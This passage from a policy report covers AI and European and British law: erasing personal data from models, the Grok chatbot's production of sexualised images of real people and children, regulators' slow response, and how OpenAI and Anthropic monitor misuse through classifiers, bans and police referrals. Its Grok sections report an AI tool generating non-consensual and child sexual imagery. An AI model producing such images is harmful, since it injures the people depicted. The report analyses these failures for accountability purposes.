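| Filtering | Blocks certain answers before the user sees them | The data may still be in the model |

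Developers can reduce retraining by splitting the training data in advance. If they train a separate small model on each of 20 parts, they need to retrain only one when somebody asks for erasure. But each model performs worse because it learns from only a twentieth of the data, so the method does not suit large language models.

Correcting a false statement can be even harder than erasing a true one, because the statement may not come from any document. A model that has seen little about someone may make up a plausible birthday. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. For a public figure, that would also limit what other people can find out.

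In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a trained model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the developer shows, with tests and documents, that the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes a three-part test in each case. Measures such as an easy way to object before training can help the developer pass.

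Where a model contains personal data, people keep their rights to access, correction and erasure. In its 2025 guidance, the French authority asks developers to retrain the model when that is proportionate, and otherwise accepts output filters. Accepting filters is reasonable given the cost of retraining, but it gives people less than the GDPR's word "erasure" suggests. Filtering is a poor remedy for models that developers publish for download, because anyone with a copy of the model can remove the filter.

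If the developer collected the data illegally, the EDPB says authorities can go as far as ordering the developer to delete the model. The FTC used the same remedy against Rite Aid, but no EU authority is known to have used it against a large language model.

### The proposals to change the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that companies could rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems. They would still have to be transparent, show that they needed the data and use as little of it as possible, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a company that could not work out who the people were, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

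According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the new definition went further than the case law and could encourage companies to look for loopholes. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group EDRi called for rejecting the whole package.

Member states have since deleted both the new definition and the legal basis for AI in their compromise text of 21 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The deletions would not make training on personal data illegal, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest in suitable cases. But developers would still have to justify each case to an authority, without a clear statement in the law to rely on.

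The changes to the GDPR have not become law, unlike the amendments to the AI Act from the same package. Member states were due to vote on their position on 29 June but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the content, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). They do not appear to have agreed by late November, and they would still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

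## Grok's sexualised images and the duties of platforms

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did harm through what its users asked it to make, rather than through how data was collected, as with Clearview and OpenAI. In late December 2025, users began telling it to undress people in photos on X, Musk's social network. EU and British law both required X to assess risky new features before launching them. X restricted the feature within about three weeks, under pressure from the public and several governments. But by early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, appears to have issued even a provisional finding on the images.

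### Three weeks of images

Grok's tools for creating and editing images became available to all users in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users needed only a photo and a few words to edit an image. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users had Grok undress children in images, put them in sexual positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

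Outsiders could only estimate the number of images from samples. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire, most of them women.

The most widely quoted estimates, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, are that Grok posted over 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and scaled up the results. The estimate for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so sampling error alone could put the true total between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

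Some sources overstate these figures. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the number is an estimate, and a sexualised image doesn't always meet the legal definition of abuse material. EDRi calls the 3 million images non-consensual, but a count of images can't show whether the people in them consented. Even a tenth as many images in 11 days would amount to a great deal of harm.

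X first responded by warning users in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool without making the tool safer. Later it blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%.

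AI Forensics and the magazine Wired reported that Grok's own website and app would make images far more explicit than those Grok made on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images that seemed to show minors. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. The Reuters finding is stronger evidence against the new safeguards, since the content found in June may date from before them.

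### The checks in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put X in this group in April 2023. Such a company goes through five steps:

1. **Risk assessment.** Every year, the company analyses the "systemic" risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content, violence against women and harm to children.
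2. **Mitigation.** It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
3. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks every year whether the company meets its duties. The company chooses the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.
4. **Publication.** The company publishes the risk report, the audit and its response to the audit.
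5. **Enforcement.** The Commission can investigate, and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

This yearly cycle is too slow for a case like Grok's. X's third risk report covered the year to June 2025 and came out in November 2025. A feature launched in December 2025 would first appear in the next report, which X published in late 2026, most of a year after the images appeared.

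The DSA therefore also requires an extra assessment before a company launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. Only this step could have prevented the harm. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025), of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, gives the example of TikTok, which overlooked this step for a programme that rewarded users of its TikTok Lite app and ended up withdrawing the programme from the EU.

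The rule is weak because the company decides whether a feature's impact is critical. Albert found that in the first year at least three auditors told their clients to write clearer policies on when to do an extra assessment. None of the three named a feature that should have had one.

### Risk reports that left out Grok

In a forthcoming study of the case, Vergnolle found that none of X's first three yearly reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, although X had built it into the network. She examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

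Grok existed before X's third report, and X had already recognised the general danger, though X could reply that the editing feature came later. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) points out that X described generative AI in its reports as a significant source of risk, including for illegal content. X apparently wrote about the technology as something other people would use to make content and bring to the platform.

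The listed safeguards fit that view. One was hashing, which turns a known abusive image into a digital fingerprint so that software can block further copies. It works well when someone uploads an old image again. But an image that Grok has just made has no fingerprint on any list, so hashing can't stop the first copy. To do that, X would have needed a safeguard inside Grok, such as refusing the request or checking the image before posting it.

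In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item" because it said its controls were managing the risk. A low rating that takes controls into account can be reasonable if someone has tested them. Vergnolle adds that X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and keeping children off parts of the platform. Those measures don't protect children who have never used X but whose photos are on it.

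Staffing may help explain the missing safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team, responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

X's fourth report is only slightly better. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But the report still presents this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere, which is very hard to defend after the events of January.

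### One auditor objected and the next gave no conclusion

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did much of what the law intended. Its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), which covers the year to August 2024, gave X negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation. Albert reports that X was the only one of the 19 companies audited that year to receive negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but did not produce the assessment.

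X had to respond to FTI's audit in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, it refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating them and might disagree with the auditor. X then hired a different firm, BDO.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. The audit examined 75 requirements:

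| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Positive, or positive with comments | 51 |
| Nothing had happened that would test the duty, so BDO checked only its design | 14 |
| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

The ten duties without a conclusion included those to assess and mitigate systemic risks. BDO explained that its overall opinion on X was "negative" only because of those ten gaps, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

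BDO's reason for saying nothing was that it didn't know what evidence or criteria the Commission was using. This is a poor reason, because an auditor can check without the Commission's file whether a risk report covers a chatbot that anyone on X can use, and FTI had reached conclusions while the same investigation was open. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the first 19 audits. Four other platforms under investigation got no conclusion on their risk duties in the first year.

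The practice means that auditors reach no conclusion where there is already reason to suspect a problem. It also lets a company under investigation avoid a second bad audit by choosing an auditor that follows the guidance. The Commission could end the practice by telling auditors that an open investigation does not excuse them from reaching a conclusion.

Better audits would still not have been enough. BDO's audit period ended six months before the editing feature reached all users, and X had ignored the critical audit it did receive. Pornhub has responded to its audits in much the same way. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year running, and that it still refuses to verify ages across its site.

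### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a case on Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it the required risk report before launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission may impose measures during the investigation if X doesn't make significant changes, or it may accept commitments from the company (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026).

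EDRi welcomed the case but called it late. The criticism has some merit, because the Commission had been investigating how X manages its risks since December 2023 and had still not reached a decision two years later. On 5 December 2025, about three weeks before the images began to spread, it fined X €120 million, but only for breaching transparency duties. A ruling that X's risk assessments were inadequate would have made it harder for X to leave Grok out of the third one.

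In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Grok case was still open in December.

The Commission's case against Meta suggests how long the Grok case could take. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would get preliminary findings on Grok in the late summer of 2028, and would still have to reply before a final decision. The Grok case should be quicker, because the main facts are public and nobody defends images of child abuse. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law here, it has little hope of enforcing it against more disputed harms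 such as disinformation. She also notes that the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less.

### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts similar duties on services where users can see one another's content. Since March 2025, these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, remove it swiftly once they know about it, and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the worst kinds, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They must also update their assessment before making any significant change, a broader trigger than the EU's "critical impact".

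Ofcom had fined an AI undressing site for lacking robust age checks before the Grok investigation began, so X would have struggled to argue that nobody could foresee this use of an image editor.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

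Ofcom narrowed its investigation on 3 February, when it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The investigation therefore covers Grok on X but not the separate Grok site and app, where AI Forensics found the most explicit images.

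The DSA may have a similar gap. On 31 August 2026 the Commission decided that ChatGPT has enough users in the EU to fall under the strictest duties, and gave OpenAI four months to comply. The separate Grok service is unlikely to meet the threshold of 45 million EU users, because more than half of its estimated 83.5 million users worldwide would have to be in the EU. If Grok is a related system, as Vergnolle argues, the duties would still cover it through X.

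In February and March Ofcom planned to run its own tests of X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled. Such tests give better evidence than BDO's review of systems and processes, and Meta's reviewer never ran this kind of test on housing advertisements. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, contains no findings from these tests on Grok's images. Ofcom did discover that some pornography on X was open to users who had not proved their age. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

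Ofcom then dropped the child protection duties from the case, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case against X and let the company reply. It promised another update by the end of the year.

Part of the delay comes from the act itself. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that a temporary court order requires about as much evidence as a permanent one. Ofcom must also show that the breach is continuing, which became harder once X had restricted Grok. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act in urgent cases without going to court. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power when it blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak. An urgent order can be wrong, so the company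 would need a quick way to challenge it.

### Privacy authorities, prosecutors and lawsuits

Data protection law may cover more than platform law because it doesn't depend on whether users can see one another's content. A fake nude of an identifiable woman is still information about her. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation. Ireland's data protection authority, which leads for the EU because X's European company is in Dublin, began its own in February 2026. Neither authority appears to have announced a decision.

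French prosecutors are treating the matter as a possible crime and searched X's Paris office in February. In March, Le Monde reported that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value. This is a suspicion rather than a charge, but if prosecutors could prove it, X could hardly present the images as an accident.

In the United States, California opened an investigation in January. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI. The two states accuse the companies of removing standard safeguards and promoting a "spicy mode" for sexual images while telling the public that it was protected. Because the states are suing under consumer protection law, they can rely on what the companies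 promised and how they designed the product, without needing a law that requires risk assessments.

According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX replied that people who made prohibited content had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. This may be true of some users, particularly those who made the most extreme images. But deliberate evasion doesn't explain why about half of a sample of 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, or why that share fell below 10% within two weeks once X changed the tool. This suggests that in December ordinary requests were enough to produce such images.

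Victims have sued too. Plaintiffs in one class action say people used Grok's tools to turn their childhood photos into abuse material. Vergnolle also cites accusations in court that xAI trained its model on such material. No court is known to have ruled on these claims. Of these routes, only a lawsuit could pay victims directly, but they first have to discover that the images exist.

### How the response compares with the speed of the harm

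| Who acted | First formal step | Known result on Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporary bans, January 2026 | Blocked access for a time |
| Ofcom | Investigation, 12 January | None; narrowed in October |
| California | Investigation, January | None |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | None |
| British and Irish privacy authorities | Investigations, early 2026 | None |
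| French prosecutors | Office search, February | None |
| Victims | Class action, 2026 | None |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | None |

If Grok produced the estimated 3 million images at an even rate, it had made about 1.9 million by the morning Ofcom first contacted X. It had made all of them before Ofcom opened its investigation. Opening an investigation within three weeks is fast for a regulator, but much too slow to prevent this kind of harm.

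Yet X changed Grok in January, before any authority had ruled against it. OPB reports that X limited the tool to subscribers in response to the bans and investigations that other countries were announcing. There was a public outcry at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. But the case resembles Italy's block on ChatGPT, in that the company acted when it risked losing users in several countries at once. Fines and court rulings could still give companies a financial reason, which X has so far lacked, to do the assessment before launching the next feature.

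### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The day after the Commission opened its case, LexisNexis' *X’s Grok deepfakes expose EU enforcement fragmentation* (2026) reported that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, was considering new prohibitions in the AI Act. Meanwhile, critics faulted the EU for failing to stop Grok under existing laws. The ban became part of the July 2026 amendments and took effect at the start of December.

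It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers aimed it at apps built for this purpose and at general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Apps that advertise undressing are clearly covered, but for a tool like Grok, the argument will be about which safeguards count as reasonable. A filter that stops 99% of forbidden requests would still let 10,000 through if users made a million. The AI Act's maximum fine for prohibited uses is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, slightly more than the DSA's 6%.

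Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She is largely right about Grok on X. The DSA already required X to assess the feature and reduce its risks, but the Commission has not reached a decision. The ban doesn't bring in a faster enforcer, because the Commission, through its AI Office, is also responsible for AI that is part of a very large platform. But the ban does simplify the legal question. The Commission can ask whether the tool makes these images and what the developer did to prevent it, without having to show that X's assessment or safeguards were inadequate for the platform as a whole, as it must under the DSA.

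The case for a ban is stronger for small sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These counts include pages where the images may have been removed or may never have existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Another 22 members had pages showing their biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing app.

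Shultz and colleagues point out that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, which the DSA's strongest duties don't cover. Victims have to find and report the images themselves, and EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas new rules in the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours. The ban now applies to the apps whatever their size, but an offshore developer can ignore a European fine, as Clearview has done. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the EU to extend the ban to pages that direct visitors to the apps and to the misuse of models that anyone can download. They also want duties for app stores, payment firms and web hosts, many of which could lose business in Europe.

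## How OpenAI and Anthropic watch for misuse

Grok posted its images on a public network, where outsiders could sample and count them. Most chatbot conversations are private, so usually only the company running the chatbot can notice misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scan conversations, ban users and report some of them to the authorities. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Neither company publishes an estimate of how much misuse it misses, and no law appears to require an outsider to measure it.

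### From a rule to a ban

Both companies start with a usage policy. OpenAI's covers threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and other illegal activity, as well as attempts to get around its safeguards, according to *Our commitment to community safety*. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give users it estimates are under 18 less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a chat if the user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

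Automated tools look for misuse that the models did not refuse. Classifiers estimate how likely a text or image is to break a rule, blocklists contain known signs of abuse, and hash matching finds copies of known illegal images. OpenAI also uses reasoning models to detect misuse. When these tools flag a conversation or account, trained staff assess it in context, since a question about poisons could come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person. Users can also report problems, which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes as the second pillar of the company's system, alongside its own detection.

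A violation can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban, but for child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* commits the company to banning the account immediately and reporting every case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports to the police.

Computer security is harder, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Anthropic (2026) restricts both clearly harmful work, such as developing ransomware, and risky work that also has legitimate uses, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for more access on some models. Anthropic also gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of partners for defensive work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Checking who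 users are is more reliable than guessing their intentions from a prompt, but it probably favours established firms over independent researchers, and a verified user can still do harm.

Companies also need to share what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each provider may see only a harmless-looking part. Anthropic and other developers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced plans this year to include non-member organisations.

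### Two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two covert campaigns that it had cut off from ChatGPT.

| | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Front | A "Social Research Center" in Latin America | Seven invented journalists |
| Main aim or subject | Damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America | The war between the US and Iran |
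| Use of ChatGPT | Mostly internal reports; also fake leaked documents and audio scripts | Improving articles, pitching to editors, writing comments |
| Known reach | Fact-checks and official denials | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| OpenAI's impact rating, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |

The internal reports were the most revealing evidence in the Russian case. The operators wrote them for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Because the operators discussed wages, hiring and firing at the center in these reports, OpenAI concluded that they controlled it and were not just working for it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The center's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

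A social network could have seen the campaign's posts but not this paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar earlier case, in which accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants online and also had ChatGPT polish their work reports.

OpenAI could compare the Russian operators' activity with public events. In March a fact-checker reported on a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information on both campaigns with the authorities, but did not attribute either to a particular state agency.

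The denials are better evidence of reach than the operators' reports, because the operators had a reason to exaggerate when writing to their bosses. But a denial doesn't show how many people believed the story, and OpenAI assigned the impact ratings itself.

The Iranian campaign's reach is even less certain. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies, although one outlet that ran its articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so outsiders can't easily check how many people read the articles. Those OpenAI found under the invented journalists' names date from July 2025 to October 2026, though the campaign may not have used ChatGPT the whole time.

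The bans probably did limited damage to either campaign. Local staff wrote most of the Russian center's material, and a banned operator can turn to another model. Publishing the findings may have done more, because it warned the center's staff and let the editors who had been accepting the Iranian articles look for the fake names. But publication hasn't stopped such operations from recurring. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed Russian accounts promoting another supposed expert group.

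### When a company calls the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a Canadian user's account for possible violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026), and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. Canadian police say the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

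The monitoring found the account, so the failure was in deciding what to do next. Banning the account did not address the danger the user posed to other people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, though nobody can know whether doing so would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* now requires staff to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under these criteria. OpenAI already knew that the account belonged to a killer, and this one case doesn't show how many harmless people it will also report to the police under the looser criteria.

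OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and credits them with disrupting violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't give a breakdown by country, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these numbers.

OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed this on to Brazil, where the man spent 54 days in custody. A court case may show that the referral saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, OpenAI should start sharing them, because they could show whether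 a user was planning a crime, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead.

Anthropic has also made such referrals. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two within six weeks, one of them over alleged threats against Anthropic's chief executive, and criticises the company for not publishing its threshold for referrals.

### What the published figures can show

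The table combines three half-yearly reports, from Anthropic (2025), the Anthropic report for late 2025 and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

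The rise in bans could reflect more users, more misuse, better detection or a crackdown on automatically created accounts. Anthropic does not say how many bans each rule led to. The 11.4 million total also includes bans for breaching its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so it is not a count of dangerous people.

The appeals suggest that mistakes have become more common. Anthropic overturned at least 42,000 bans on appeal, or about 0.4% of the total. If the people who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

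Reports of child abuse material are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic lists 15,079. ChatGPT can generate images and Claude's output is text, so users have different opportunities for abuse. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user or one image, so the number of reports can exceed the number of offenders. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads to known images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Anthropic's report for early 2025 did not mention this classifier, so part of the increase in the company's NCMEC reports since then may come from better tools.

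None of these figures shows how much the companies miss. If a company bans 1,000 fraudsters, it may have caught 80% of 1,250 or 10% of 10,000. Reviewing random conversations would not help much in measuring the rarest and worst misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 involves planning a serious attack, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about one.

A better method is to have outside testers submit agreed examples of misuse from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team. If the team finds 60 out of 100, its detection rate for that kind of example is about 60%. Real offenders may behave differently, but even a rough rate would make the number of bans much easier to interpret.

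Neither company can monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best of these are only some months behind the strongest closed models, so a fall in bans at OpenAI or Anthropic could mean that offenders had moved to a model nobody monitors. Provider monitoring is limited by this but still useful, because many offenders will use whatever is most convenient. The Russian operators, for example, kept using ChatGPT to write routine reports.

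### The privacy cost of monitoring

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and monitoring means a stranger may read some of it. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve planning violence. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flagged conversations would not involve planning violence.

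Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours a day. A company can hire more than 100 full-time reviewers, raise the classifier's threshold and miss more misuse, or let a backlog build up. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI's review team is tiny and cannot keep up.

The police can also ask a company for the data it stores. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly double the 75 it received in the previous six months. In that earlier period, it handed over content from 84 accounts, a very small share of the total.

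One way to limit the intrusion is to show staff patterns instead of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe such a system, built at Anthropic, in *Clio*:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a description of each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
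4. A model checks the descriptions for private information before staff see them.

Without reading any conversations, an employee might learn that several thousand of them were about writing fake product reviews. This is better than reading chats at random, and it can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for.

Summarising conversations in groups protects privacy least when the company wants to act on misuse. To ban someone, staff need to know which account is responsible, so for safety investigations Anthropic can keep the results linked to accounts and restrict who may see them. Dropping small groups from the results also hides attackers who act alone. Software still has to process every conversation it summarises, and some users will object to that even if no person reads the result.

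### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet these duties and keeps a separate voluntary policy that can go further.

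New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. The code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. It also requires outside evaluators to test these models, with some exceptions.

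The White House accord of 29 September is looser. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| | Misuse covered | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | State receives reports; no outside audit required | $1 million per violation |
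| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and manipulation | AI Office; usually outside evaluators under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Unclear until the standards appear | Auditors the companies hire | None in the accord |

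Most everyday misuse falls outside the state laws. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, because the number of victims was too low and the shooter used a gun. The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns would not have qualified either.

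The EU's rules come closer. Developers have to consider manipulation before anyone is hurt, and a single death can count as a serious incident if the model directly or indirectly led to it. But a user's mention of a planned attack to a chatbot may not meet that test, and an influence campaign aimed at Latin America is unlikely to be the AI Office's top priority. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but no such fine appears to have become public.

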